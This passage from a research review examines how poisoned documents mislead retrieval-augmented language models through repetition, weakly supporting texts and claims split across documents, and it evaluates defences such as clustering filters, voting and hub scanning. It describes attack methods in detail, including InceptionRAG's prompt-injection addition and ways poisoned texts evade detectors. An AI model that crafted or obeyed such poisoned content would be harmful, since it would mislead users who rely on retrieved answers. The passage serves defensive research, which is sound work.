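| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The results for Llama 3.2 differ from those of Schuster and colleagues, who tested the same size of the same model. In their experiment, repeating one source's table was enough to shift the model's preference. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, three copies from one outlet had no such effect, but using three outlets had a large one. The tasks may explain this difference. Schuster and colleagues asked the model to choose between two answers on the page, where the repeated answer takes up more of the text. Metales and colleagues asked whether a single statement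 was true, with nothing to compare it with. Repetition bias therefore depends on the question and on what else is in the context, so a developer can't measure it just once for each model.

More copies of a report weren't always more persuasive. When the number of identical reports rose from three to ten, the share of false statements judged true fell from 71% to 44% on Llama 3.2 and from 90% to 50% on Phi-4. Some of Phi-4's drop came from answers that gave no verdict, but most of the drop remained when Metales and colleagues excluded those answers.

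The note about a common source had little effect on the two small models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false statement, but it also rejected the true statements about invented people. If it had only been counting the three copies as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the false statements, as it did when given a single report. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model took the note as a warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's most worrying result is that it judged all 80 false statements true when three reports made them in different words. Differently worded reports from separate outlets look like independent confirmation, but one attacker can produce them as easily as copies.

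### Whether reasoning models do better

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which might help it notice that two documents have the same origin. None of these 2026 studies repeats Schuster and colleagues' three conditions on a reasoning model, but several test whether reasoning prevents the same kind of error.

Asking ordinary models to reason first has given little protection. In GroupQA, it changed the average probability of a "yes" by about half a percentage point or less. Naphade takes this as a sign that the written reasoning mostly justifies an answer the model would have given anyway, though larger changes in opposite directions on different questions could have cancelled out in the average. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained to reason, also changed its answer more often after paraphrases than after distinct documents.

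Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, studied agreement between AI agents rather than documents. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly every time, then showed it other agents giving a wrong answer. On facts that Qwen3-30B knew less securely, judging by its answers to related questions, its accuracy fell from 76% to 60% as more agents gave the wrong answer. The model was considerably more accurate when one agent gave the right answer than when all of them gave the wrong one. A single misleading item in the context also cut the reasoning version's accuracy on less securely known facts to 77%, compared with 71% for the ordinary version, although the two models faced different questions. Telling ordinary models to think step by step sometimes made them less accurate. Asking a model to reconsider its first answer in a second turn helped in nearly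 every test.

Newer models differ widely in how much the independence of sources affects their answers. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) compared otherwise identical cases in which reports came from separate observations or from the same one. This difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6 Sol would treat copies as independent evidence. The cases also gave each source's past accuracy, which may have determined the model's choices regardless of independence. In another of the paper's tests, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record.

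A model can also recognise that documents share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, because one clinical trial often leads to several publications. In one case, GPT-5.5 had already read the main report of STRIVE, a trial of a migraine drug. When asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, it chose correctly in all ten attempts. But when it had to combine the evidence in a separate request, it marked a later analysis of STRIVE as independent confirmation in all five attempts. It did the same for two other treatments.

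Instructing the model to group the papers by trial removed most of the problem. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five attempts without the instruction. With the instruction, it never made the error and still counted the paper from a separate trial as new support. Five treatments are a small sample, and repeating a request five times shows only that the answer is stable. But the model was using its reasoning mode, and it could identify the trials from the passages when asked. The second task didn't prompt it to use that information.

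Reasoning models performed best in a test by Shao and colleagues that gave them all the information they needed for the calculation. Each of the 2,976 problems contained six reports from two sources about a hidden yes-or-no fact. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both reasoning at low effort, came within 0.001 of the exact Bayesian probability in all but one or two problems.

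Three other models, none of which used a reasoning mode, gave copies far too much weight. When the three reports from a source were certain to agree, they should have counted as one report. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.9 reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. In the example with odds of 1 to 9, a weight of 2.9 would raise the probability of the claim to 73% instead of 25%. Reasoning isn't the only difference between these models and the two accurate ones, so the test doesn't show that reasoning alone removes the error. A fourth model without reasoning, GPT-6 Luna, made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to the prior probability.

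The task was harder in a follow-up with 998 of the problems, where the prompt described the dependence in words and left out some of the numbers. Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 problems and Sol in 435. Some drop in accuracy was unavoidable, because the models no longer had all the information that the exact answer used. A RAG system usually gives its model even less information, and an attacker has good reason to hide that several documents have one author.

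An operator can tell the model to count each source only once, but this can make answers worse as well as better. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. It moved Haiku 5.5 closer to the correct probability when a source's reports were copies, and further away by about the same amount when their errors were independent. Opus 5.5 and Sol followed the instruction exactly. It did not improve their answers when the reports were copies, because both models already discounted copies without it, and in all other cases it made them discard real evidence.

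## Experiments on documents that mislead only in combination, and the reasoning they require

In the experiments on agreement, every supporting document stated the whole claim. An attacker can also split a false claim across documents, so that a model reaches it only by combining them. The evidence only partly supports the expectation that such attacks need more reasoning, both from the attacker, who has to plan how the pieces fit, and from the model, which has to join them.

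### Redundant, weakly supporting and interlocking documents

Suppose an attacker wants a RAG system to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, which France won. The simplest plan is to add redundant documents, each with the false claim that Argentina won. PoisonedRAG works this way, and in the removal tests one of its texts was usually enough.

Weakly supporting documents only make the false answer somewhat more likely. One might describe celebrations in Buenos Aires in July 2018, and another might praise the Argentine squad. Suppose the false answer starts at odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and the model lets each text multiply the odds by 1.5. One text raises the probability to 14%. Five raise it to 46%:

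1/9 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.84, a probability of 46%

Removing one of the five lowers the probability to 36%, so every text contributes but none is essential.

The false answer follows from interlocking documents only when the model has all of them.

The three designs therefore differ in what happens when an experimenter removes a document. Knowing how the attacker meant the documents to work isn't enough to predict the result, because a model may take the false answer from a document that was supposed to be harmless alone.

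### Five texts with weak support

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) reports the main test in RAG of documents that each weakly support a false answer. The attack adds five short texts per question. Each text is mostly ordinary material on the subject, with a small part that favours the false answer. The texts favour it in different ways, and one states it fairly openly.

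They ran the attack in all 108 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of databases and two language models, then used regression to estimate each choice's average effect on the ASR. Poisoning both of two databases instead of one raised it by 11.0 percentage points. Passing on the top 5 documents instead of the top 2 raised it by 7.6 points, and adding a second, clean database lowered it by 8.4 points.

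Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack works because weak signals accumulate in the context. The results are compatible with that, but the effect of k has a simpler explanation. The top 5 contained at least one poisoned text 14.1 percentage points more often than the top 2 did. If one poisoned text was sometimes enough for the attack to succeed, retrieving one more often could account for the whole rise in ASR. The experiment had no removal test to separate these explanations, and the text that states the claim openly might have been responsible for much of the attack's success.

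Both databases held the same honest documents, so the second added copies rather than new evidence. Adding a clean copy lowered the ASR, but poisoning that copy as well raised it to 11.0, which is 2.6 points above the 8.4 measured with a single poisoned database. The balance between honest and poisoned text therefore seems to have mattered more than the total amount of either. We would also expect this from repetition bias, which in this case favoured the truth.

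Pereira and colleagues also measured how openly the texts revealed their purpose, and most of the material passed as normal. But their score gives the most weight to sentences that name the false answer, so texts written to support an answer indirectly will do well even if another detector would notice them.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested a related attack on AI agents that read social media. They arranged true posts about real events so that the posts suggested a rumour none of them stated. In one case, the posts described hostages in a Sydney café and gave a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. In 223 such feeds, they deleted the post that most favoured the rumour when a model read it alone. Averaged over six models, this reversed acceptance of the rumour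 in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random.

Some posts mattered more than others, but in most feeds no single post was decisive. We would expect this if each post supported the rumour only weakly, but also if the model already treated the rumour as true, which is possible because the events were well known.

### A false answer split between two texts

InceptionRAG, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the security conference CCS in 2026, uses interlocking documents. Their own example is the World Cup question. The attacker chooses a stand-in for the real subject, in this case the winner of the 2016 Olympic football tournament. One text says that Argentina won that tournament (in fact, Brazil did). The other says that the same team won the 2016 Olympics and the 2018 World Cup. Neither text says that Argentina won the World Cup, but it follows from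 the two together:

World Cup winner = Olympic winner

Olympic winner = Argentina

therefore World Cup winner = Argentina

The deduction is valid and takes one step, but its premises are false. The stand-in can also be invented, such as a made-up television series, so that the corpus and the model's training data contain nothing about it that would contradict the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues added one such pair per question and set k to 10, as in their test of PoisonedRAG. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ASR was 88.0% on Natural Questions, 90.3% on HotpotQA and 83.3% on MS MARCO. They counted every output that contained the false answer as a success. When people judged a sample of the outputs, the rates differed by at most five percentage points.

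These figures are for texts with an optimised addition, meant to make the model combine the two texts and trust them over honest ones. Without this addition, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 42.0% on Natural Questions, 66.0% on HotpotQA and 40.0% on MS MARCO. The table gives averages over the three datasets and includes results for PoisonedRAG with the same number of texts.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, two texts | InceptionRAG without the addition | InceptionRAG in full |
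|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 43% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 49% | 87% |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 46% | 46% | 84% |

Splitting the claim didn't make it more convincing than stating it outright. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the split texts without the addition averaged 46% and PoisonedRAG averaged 49%. With every model, the split texts did better than PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and worse on MS MARCO. Splitting is attractive to an attacker because a filter that inspects one document at a time may miss the claim.

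The optimised addition therefore accounts for nearly half of the full attack's success. Parts of it are instructions to the model on how to treat the documents, so the full attack mixes false evidence with prompt injection. A version of the addition shared by all questions gave an average ASR of 48%, though the paper's breakdown of successful attacks implies about 57%. The rest of the gain came from adjusting the addition to each question, with up to 25 tries on the target system. PoisonedRAG had no such tries, so the comparison between the complete attacks is uneven.

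It is also unclear how often the model combined the two texts. A text about the Olympics isn't close to a question about the World Cup, so Zhang and colleagues add the target question's wording to get the text retrieved. In their published examples, the text about the stand-in opens with the user's question and later gives the false answer as a fact about something similar. A model could take the answer from that text without using the link.

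This is a general difficulty for interlocking documents. Each document has to look unrelated to the question to seem harmless, but it has to be close to the question in embedding space to reach the top-k. An attacker who edits a document to make it more likely to be retrieved therefore also makes it look less harmless.

Testing each text alone would have shown how often the link mattered, but the paper reports no such test. Its proposed defence, HODOR, has the model answer from each document separately and takes a majority vote. HODOR reduced the ASR, but this doesn't show how often the link mattered, because a vote among ten documents could override two poisoned ones even if each worked alone.

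### What the attacker has to work out

Zou and colleagues make each PoisonedRAG text separately, usually in one to three attempts, so if one turns out badly, the others still work. In an interlocking attack, the retriever must fetch every text, the texts must describe the stand-in consistently or the link fails, and none should give the false claim away. Changing one text can spoil another that was fine before. If an attacker has ten drafts of each of two texts, checking the drafts separately takes 20 checks, while checking every pair takes 100. With three texts, checking the drafts separately takes 30 checks, and checking every combination takes 1,000.

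InceptionRAG actually made about 42 calls to the target system per question, whereas producing five PoisonedRAG texts takes roughly 6 to 14 attempts and no access to the target system. Of those 42 calls, 40 are each question's share of 4,000 calls that served 100 questions, so someone who wanted to falsify a single answer in the same way would have to make all 4,000.

The number of calls to a model measures trial and error, though, and most of the calls were used to optimise the addition. The two basic texts need very little planning for each question. Their logical pattern is always the same, so a language model can choose a stand-in and write both texts in a few requests. The researchers did the difficult thinking once, when they devised the pattern. Since these texts had an average ASR of 46% without the addition, a moderately successful interlocking attack doesn't seem to require much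 more reasoning than PoisonedRAG.

An attacker who may use only true statements has a harder task, because they can't invent the missing link. There is some evidence that planning helps here. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the attack with true posts, compared two ways of preparing the posts about one event, the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Models accepted 26.8% of the rumours when a single prompt prepared the posts, and 77.0% when several instances of a model selected, ordered, criticised and revised them. Without the criticism and revision, the rate fell to 63.5%, and without the ordering, to 69.7%.

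The same modest model, GPT-4.1 mini, filled all the roles, so the gain didn't require a more capable model. It came from a longer procedure that made more model calls and used different prompts from the simpler variants, so the experiment doesn't show how much dividing the roles contributed.

### The cost of retrieving every piece

Needing several pieces also makes retrieval harder. Suppose the retriever fetches each of two poisoned texts for 80% of questions, and the two outcomes are independent. If the texts interlock, the attack can work only when both arrive:

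0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

If the texts are redundant, one is enough, and the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

The gap widens with more texts. The retriever would return all five interlocking texts for only 33% of questions, but at least one of five redundant texts for almost all questions. To have two interlocking texts both retrieved for 80% of questions, the attacker would need each to be retrieved for about 89%.

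In practice, the outcomes aren't independent. Both texts compete with the same legitimate documents, so they are likely to succeed and fail on the same questions. If they always succeeded and failed together, both would be retrieved 80% of the time. In the worst case for the attacker, they would never fail on the same question, and both would be retrieved 60% of the time.

InceptionRAG largely avoided this problem. Both texts reached the top 10 for 95% to 100% of questions on the three retrievers that Zhang and colleagues tried. On Contriever, this remained true when they reworded the questions after preparing the texts. But the attacker had written both texts for a known question, and they only had to rank somewhere in the top 10. An attacker who relies on a document written by somebody else has much less control over whether both are retrieved.

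### One poisoned passage and one honest one

Dahal and Xiong tested such a combination, which they call split knowledge, in 311 cases based on HotpotQA. In each case, they added one passage that should lead to the false answer only when combined with an honest passage already in the corpus.

They then ran the removal test that is missing for InceptionRAG. The model answered with both passages in the context, with each one alone, and with neither, while the other retrieved passages stayed the same. A case counted as true combination only if the false answer appeared with both passages and in none of the other three conditions.

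| Retriever and model | Cases with the false answer | Added passage was enough alone | Needed both passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 27 of 311 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 18 of 311 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 18 of 311 | 14 | 0 |

Even the first column overstates the attack a little, because 8 to 10 answers in each row already contained the false answer before any poisoning. Successes that depended on combining documents were very rare. In most apparent successes, the added passage was enough by itself, although Dahal and Xiong had designed it not to be. The same may well be true of many successes of InceptionRAG, whose texts contain the question itself.

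Retrieval explains part of the low numbers. The model couldn't combine the two passages unless both were retrieved, and with Contriever both reached the top 5 in only 149 of the 311 cases (48%). The seven true combinations are still just 4.7% of those 149 cases.

### Whether better reasoners are easier to mislead

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to their attack. On Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded for 88.0% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They argue that small models often fail to connect the two texts. The split-knowledge test results suggest the opposite, since the 8B model produced seven true combinations and the 70B model produced none.

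The two experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. InceptionRAG's attacker wrote both pieces and stated the link between them outright. In the split-knowledge test, one piece was an honest passage not written for the attack, so the connection was probably harder to see. That test also had nothing like InceptionRAG's optimised addition, which was tuned on the target system.

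The measures of success differ even more. Zhang and colleagues counted every false answer, whichever text produced it, while Dahal and Xiong counted only those that disappeared when either passage was missing. Counting every false answer raises Dahal and Xiong's totals from seven to 27 for the 8B model and from none to 18 for the 70B model. The larger model still did better, but the contrast is less stark.

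Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size. Llama-2-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from different companies and different years, and Google hasn't published Gemini's size. Gemini may be better at using a context of ten documents or at following the instructions in the optimised addition. The two Llama models in the split-knowledge test are more closely related, but the larger one belongs to a later release, and Dahal and Xiong ran it in a compressed form. The counts are also small. If both models were equally prone to true combination, there would be about a 1 in 128 chance that all seven cases came from the smaller one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But changing only the retriever cut the smaller model's count from seven to two.

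The 70B model resisted the claim divided between documents, but it was not hard to mislead in general. A single PoisonedRAG text produced the false answer for 57 of 100 HotpotQA questions with the 70B model and 60 with the 8B model.

InceptionRAG's results without the optimised addition are a better guide to the effect of reasoning, because the model could then rely only on the two texts and their logic. The average ASR was 43% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% for Grok 4 Fast, the only one of the three that reasons before it answers. If reasoning ability were the main factor, Grok should have had a clearly higher ASR than GPT-3.5. The deduction may be easy enough for all three models, in which case other differences between them would determine the results.

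The experiments with true posts allow comparisons within model families. The table gives the share of rumours that models accepted in Hu and colleagues' tests.

| Family, from smallest to largest | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B) | 55.4% | 67.1% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (1.5B, 7B, 14B) | 71.6% | 79.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (nano, mini, full) | 85.5% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

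Acceptance rose with size in the Qwen family and fell with size in the GPT-4.1 family. One possible explanation is that size affects two abilities. To be misled by a combination, a model has to notice the connection and then accept it, so

chance of being misled = chance of noticing × chance of accepting

Some invented numbers show how vulnerability could rise and then fall as models improve. A small model might notice half of the connections and accept 90% of those, or 45% of the total. A medium model might notice 90% and accept 80% of those, or 72% of the total. A large model might notice nearly all of them but accept only half, or about 49% of the total. On this account, the Qwen models would be on the rising part of the curve and the GPT-4.1 models on the falling part. A comparison of two models could therefore find the better one either more or less vulnerable, depending on which two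 the researchers choose.

Asking a model to reason step by step has not helped in the few tests available. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.0% to 81.7% with the distilled DeepSeek model of the same size. These increases are small and come from two small models, but they suggest that the models used the additional reasoning to build the story rather than to check it.

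Better reasoning should also help less against InceptionRAG than against misleading arrangements of true posts. A count of 13 people doesn't establish that there were 13 hostages, and a careful reasoner can reject that inference without knowing anything about the sources. InceptionRAG's deduction is valid, so a reasoner who believes both texts has to conclude that Argentina won the World Cup. It can avoid the error only by doubting one of the texts, for example because other documents name France. Recognising a bad inference and distrusting a source are different skills, and a model may improve at only one of them.

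Models can also join pieces of a command. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), agents reassembled instructions split between two tool outputs in 41% to 48% of attempts, although the setup included cues that encouraged them to do so.

Newer models may resist suggestion better. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, acceptance fell from 91.5% with Claude 3 Haiku to 76.7% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and neither the Haiku results nor the InceptionRAG results show how those models would treat a valid deduction from false documents.

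## Experiments on defences: what each assumes about closeness and agreement

A RAG system has no list of true facts to check its documents against, so most defences rely on closeness and agreement, which attackers also manipulate. These defences interpret the two properties in opposite ways. Some remove documents that are very alike, because one person probably wrote them all. Others keep the largest group of documents that agree, because most of the corpus is probably not poisoned. The first kind can therefore remove five matching documents that the second kind might keep. Other defences make the model read each document separately.

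### Filters that treat likeness as suspicious

Many attacks get their texts retrieved by including the wording of the question, which ordinary documents hardly ever contain. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes any document containing a near-copy of the user's question. With the filter in place, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG succeeded on less than 12% of questions with every model and dataset. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The filter does not stop texts that reach the top-k without copying the question, such as those in Jung and colleagues' own attack, which still succeeded on 75% to 78% of HotpotQA questions with the three open models they tested.

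Other checks on single documents did worse. Filtering out high-perplexity text left PoisonedRAG's ASR at 65% on HotpotQA, presumably because a language model had written the claims in ordinary prose. A reranker left the ASR between 62% and 69% across the three datasets, as expected, since it ranks relevant text higher.

TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, compares the retrieved documents with one another. It divides their embeddings into two clusters and removes any cluster whose average internal cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.88 by default. The language model then discards any remaining documents that conflict with what it learnt in training.

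Geometry gives this kind of filter something to work with. Suppose ten poisoned documents have embeddings of length 1 and each has a cosine of 0.8 with the question. Their average embedding then has a dot product of 0.8 with the question, so its length is at least 0.8. The square of that length, 0.64, is the lowest possible average cosine over all 100 pairings, ten of which pair a document with itself and have a cosine of 1. For two different documents, the average is therefore at least

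(64 − 10) / 90 = 0.60

At a cosine of 0.9 with the question, the minimum rises to 0.79. Documents can't all be very close to one question and far from one another. Jung and colleagues prove more generally that the documents' average squared distance from their own centre can't exceed their average squared distance from the question. The limit applies to the retriever's embeddings, so a filter that clusters with a different model can rely on it only as far as the two models agree.

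An attacker who adds more documents can make the attack easier to detect. Jung and colleagues tested their own attack against TrustRAG on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with k = 5, varying the number of poisoned documents per question.

| Poisoned documents per question | Poisoned share before filtering | Poisoned share after filtering | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 70% | 29.1% |
| 15 | 93% | 71% | 26.8% |
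| 20 | 93% | 66% | 24.0% |
| 25 | 95% | 48% | 19.0% |

Ten documents already filled nearly the whole top 5, so the other 15 could add no further support. Jung and colleagues think that the larger set formed a denser cluster, which TrustRAG could separate more easily. The sharp drop in surviving documents at 25 supports this, but the smaller declines in ASR before that don't closely match the share of documents that survived. The texts also became shorter as their number rose, which may have contributed.

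CorruptRAG shows the same effect more strongly. It succeeded against TrustRAG on 30.0% of HotpotQA questions with one document per question, but on only 8.3% with ten documents made from the same template. CorruptRAG doesn't need agreement between documents to persuade the model, so the nine extra documents mainly made the attack easier to filter out.

Honest documents on one subject can also be very alike. Jung and colleagues ran TrustRAG without any attack on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learnt about in training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% that the model achieved with no documents at all. Accuracy never exceeded 12.6% at any of the ten thresholds they tried. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%, but the model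 could answer 37.2% of those questions from memory. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show up in a test on well-known facts. People use RAG largely for facts the model doesn't know, where the loss would be greatest.

A filter that looks for similar pairs may also fail when the attacker adds only one document. RAGDefender estimates how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned, finds the most similar pairs, and removes the documents that appear in those pairs most often. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) tested it on HotpotQA by placing poisoned documents directly among the five that the model read. With two poisoned documents, RAGDefender cut the ASR from 77% to 32%. With one, the ASR was 68% without the defence and 70% with it, and accuracy fell from 15% to 10%. A single poisoned document has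 no other poisoned document to pair with, so the filter probably removed clean documents that resembled each other. But when the model read ten documents, RAGDefender reduced the ASR of a single poisoned one from 66% to 25%, so the weakness also depends on how many documents the model reads.

### Detectors that look for odd retrieval scores

A detector can also use the scores the retriever has already calculated. Dahal and Xiong tested several such detectors on PoisonedRAG. The two most successful measured how widely the scores of the five retrieved documents were spread and the gaps between those scores. The researchers used 500 questions without poisoning to set each alarm threshold, aiming for false alarms on 1% of them. When an alarm went off, the system declined to answer.

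On HotpotQA, with one poisoned text, both detectors caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the false answer. With five poisoned texts, they caught none of 96. On Natural Questions, they caught 32 and 36 of 64 with one poisoned text, and one of 92 with five. Detection fell in the same way with another language model, and it still fell when Dahal and Xiong gave all texts the same length limit and used cosine similarity instead of the dot product.

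Suppose, for example, that the honest documents for a question score between 0.90 and 0.95 and poisoned ones score about 1.40. A single poisoned document then scores about 0.45 higher than the next one. If all five documents are poisoned, their scores are as close together as those of five honest documents. In the HotpotQA experiment, all five documents were poisoned for every question, so the detectors had no honest score for comparison.

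The scores still contained a strong signal. Dahal and Xiong also tested the lowest of the five scores, after deciding in advance whether high or low values would count as suspicious. With five poisoned texts, this rule ranked almost every poisoned list as less suspicious than the clean ones. Reversing the rule would have separated poisoned lists from clean ones almost perfectly, but the researchers did not reverse it because that would have fitted the detector to an attack they had already seen.

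Density can therefore hide poisoned texts from some detectors and expose them to others. The gap and spread detectors compare the retrieved documents with one another, so five poisoned texts make each other harder to detect. TrustRAG compares a cluster's tightness with a fixed threshold, which five similar texts can exceed whatever else is in the top-k. TrustRAG reduced the outputs containing the false answer from 96 to 32 on the five-text HotpotQA attack that the score detectors missed entirely.

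This is a good reason to combine detectors. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, cluster the documents in a second embedding space, filter them for signs that a text was built from separate parts, then have a language model check them for consistency. They also tested an attacker who knew the design and reworded the texts to avoid the structural filter. On Natural Questions, the consistency check cut that attacker's attack success rate from 32% to 15%. But the defence added 16 to 19 seconds to each query, which is too slow for most chat or search products.

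### Scanning the corpus for hubs

The defences described so far act after someone asks a question. An operator can also scan the corpus beforehand for hubs, the documents that lie close to unusually many queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that does this.

The scanner runs a large sample of queries drawn from the centres of clusters in the corpus, from random documents and, where available, from real users. It counts how often each document appears in the results, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then compares each document's count with the median count across all documents. It uses the median because a very strong hub would raise the mean and so look less extreme, but would hardly change the median.

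A popular honest document can also have a high count, so the scanner checks how many different subjects the document is retrieved for. If a share p of a document's appearances comes from each group of queries, and there are n groups, the spread is

spread = −(sum of p × log p) / log n

A document retrieved equally often for all groups has a spread of 1, and one retrieved for a single group has a spread of 0. The scanner also makes small random changes to the queries and checks whether they still retrieve the document.

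In tests on two image collections and one collection of financial texts, the scanner found 90% of the planted hubs when the operator inspected the most suspicious 0.2% of items, and all of them at 0.4%. In a corpus of a million documents, however, 0.2% is 2,000 documents. If an attacker had planted ten, the operator would spend nearly all of the inspection time on legitimate ones.

A hub aimed at one subject has a low spread and may not stand out in the corpus as a whole. Scanning each subject separately found all the targeted hubs that the general scan had missed. A PoisonedRAG text is even harder to find, because it is hardly ever retrieved for questions other than its target and so would look like any other rarely used document. Hub scanning protects against an attacker who wants one document to reach many queries, but probably does little against one who adds a few documents for each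 question.

### Defences that trust the majority

The simplest way to use agreement is a vote. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the most common answer wins. If someone asks when people first landed on the moon and the attacker's documents give 1971, the vote returns 1971 only if that is the most common answer.

| Five retrieved documents | Votes for 1969 | Votes for 1971 | Result |
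|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest with the date, 2 poisoned | 3 | 2 | 1969 |
| 2 honest with the date, 3 poisoned | 2 | 3 | 1971 |
| 1 honest with the date, 2 honest without it, 2 poisoned | 1 | 2 | 1971 |

If every honest document yields the right answer when the model reads it alone, the vote is correct as long as fewer than half of the documents are poisoned. The last row shows how much the vote depends on every honest document yielding the right answer. The attacker only has to outnumber the documents that contain the answer, and in the earlier check of Natural Questions by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, most questions had fewer than three such documents in the top 5.

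PoisonedRAG texts usually take all or nearly all of the places among the retrieved documents, so a vote can't stop the attack. Jung and colleagues tested voting with ten PoisonedRAG texts per question in the corpus, and the attack success rate remained between 49% and 65%. CorruptRAG, with only one text, succeeded on 11% to 22% of questions against the same defence. A single poisoned document among five can still win the vote if the other four don't answer the question.

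*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a majority in a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. It runs a separate open model on the question alone and records the hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed by the end of the text. It then repeats this with each retrieved document added to the question, and subtracts the first list from each of the others to measure how each document shifted the model's state.

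RAGSentinel keeps the numbers that changed most, shortens unusually large shifts, and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the subject that all the documents share. From the remainders z₁ to zₖ it calculates the geometric median, the point c that minimises the total distance

|z₁ − c| + |z₂ − c| + … + |zₖ − c|

It scores each document by how far its direction is from those of c and its nearest neighbours. It then passes at most half of the documents, rounded up, to the language model that writes the answer.

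On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three honest documents are at 1, 2 and 3 and two poisoned ones are at 20, the mean is 9.2 but the median is 3, which is among the honest documents. Moving the poisoned documents to 2,000 wouldn't change the median. But if a third poisoned document at 20 replaces the honest one at 3, the median becomes 20, and the filter would keep the poisoned documents and remove the honest ones.

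Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel selects no poisoned documents if three assumptions hold. Poisoned documents must make up less than half of the top-k, the unpoisoned documents must shift the model in similar directions, and every poisoned document must be clearly separated from every unpoisoned one. They report low attack success rates for three attacks, even when the attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to the separate model.

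The guarantee is mathematically valid, but an operator can't check its assumptions without already knowing which documents are poisoned. Unpoisoned documents may also shift the model in different directions if one contains the answer and the rest are only on a related topic. Attackers also have a reason to avoid a clear separation between poisoned and unpoisoned documents. Dekel and colleagues found that poisoned documents succeeded slightly more often when their embeddings were close to those of the unpoisoned documents (42% against 39% with an ordinary Llama model on Natural Questions). This is only indirect evidence, because RAGSentinel measures how documents shift the model, not their embeddings.

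*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) defines the majority by contradictions. It draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two that contradict each other, then selects the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If three documents give the honest date and two give a false one, it selects the three honest documents. In the last row of the voting table, the two documents without a date contradict no other document, so they fit in either set. The poisoned set then has four documents and the honest set three, so the attacker wins again.

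If two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. It treats rank as a sign of reliability, which may be reasonable if a search engine's ranking considers a website's reputation. But if the ranking depends only on closeness to the question, the tie-break favours whoever wrote the closest text.

Zhang and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph and RAGDefender against InceptionRAG, the attack that splits a claim between two texts. They also tested a filter based on RAGForensics, in which a language model inspects each document separately and removes those likely to cause a wrong answer. Only two of the ten retrieved documents could be poisoned, so the attacker never had a majority. The table gives average attack success rates over the three datasets with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

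| Defence | PoisonedRAG, two texts | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 87% |
| Contradiction graph | 45% | 70% |
| Inspection of single documents | 10% | 51% |
| RAGDefender | 7% | 32% |

The contradiction graph did little, although honest documents outnumbered poisoned ones by at least four to one. Most of the honest documents probably did not contradict the false answer. RAGDefender did far better by treating agreement between documents as suspicious. It also worked fairly well against InceptionRAG, perhaps because InceptionRAG's two texts both repeat the question and so resemble each other. Inspecting documents one at a time stopped most PoisonedRAG texts but missed many claims split across documents.

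### Reading documents separately

Voting also means that the model reads documents separately or in small groups. RobustRAG, one of the first defences with a formal guarantee, has the model answer from each document or group and then combines the answers, in one version by their keywords. HODOR, the defence against InceptionRAG, works similarly. This prevents the model from combining parts of a claim that are spread across documents it reads separately, whether the claim is true or false.

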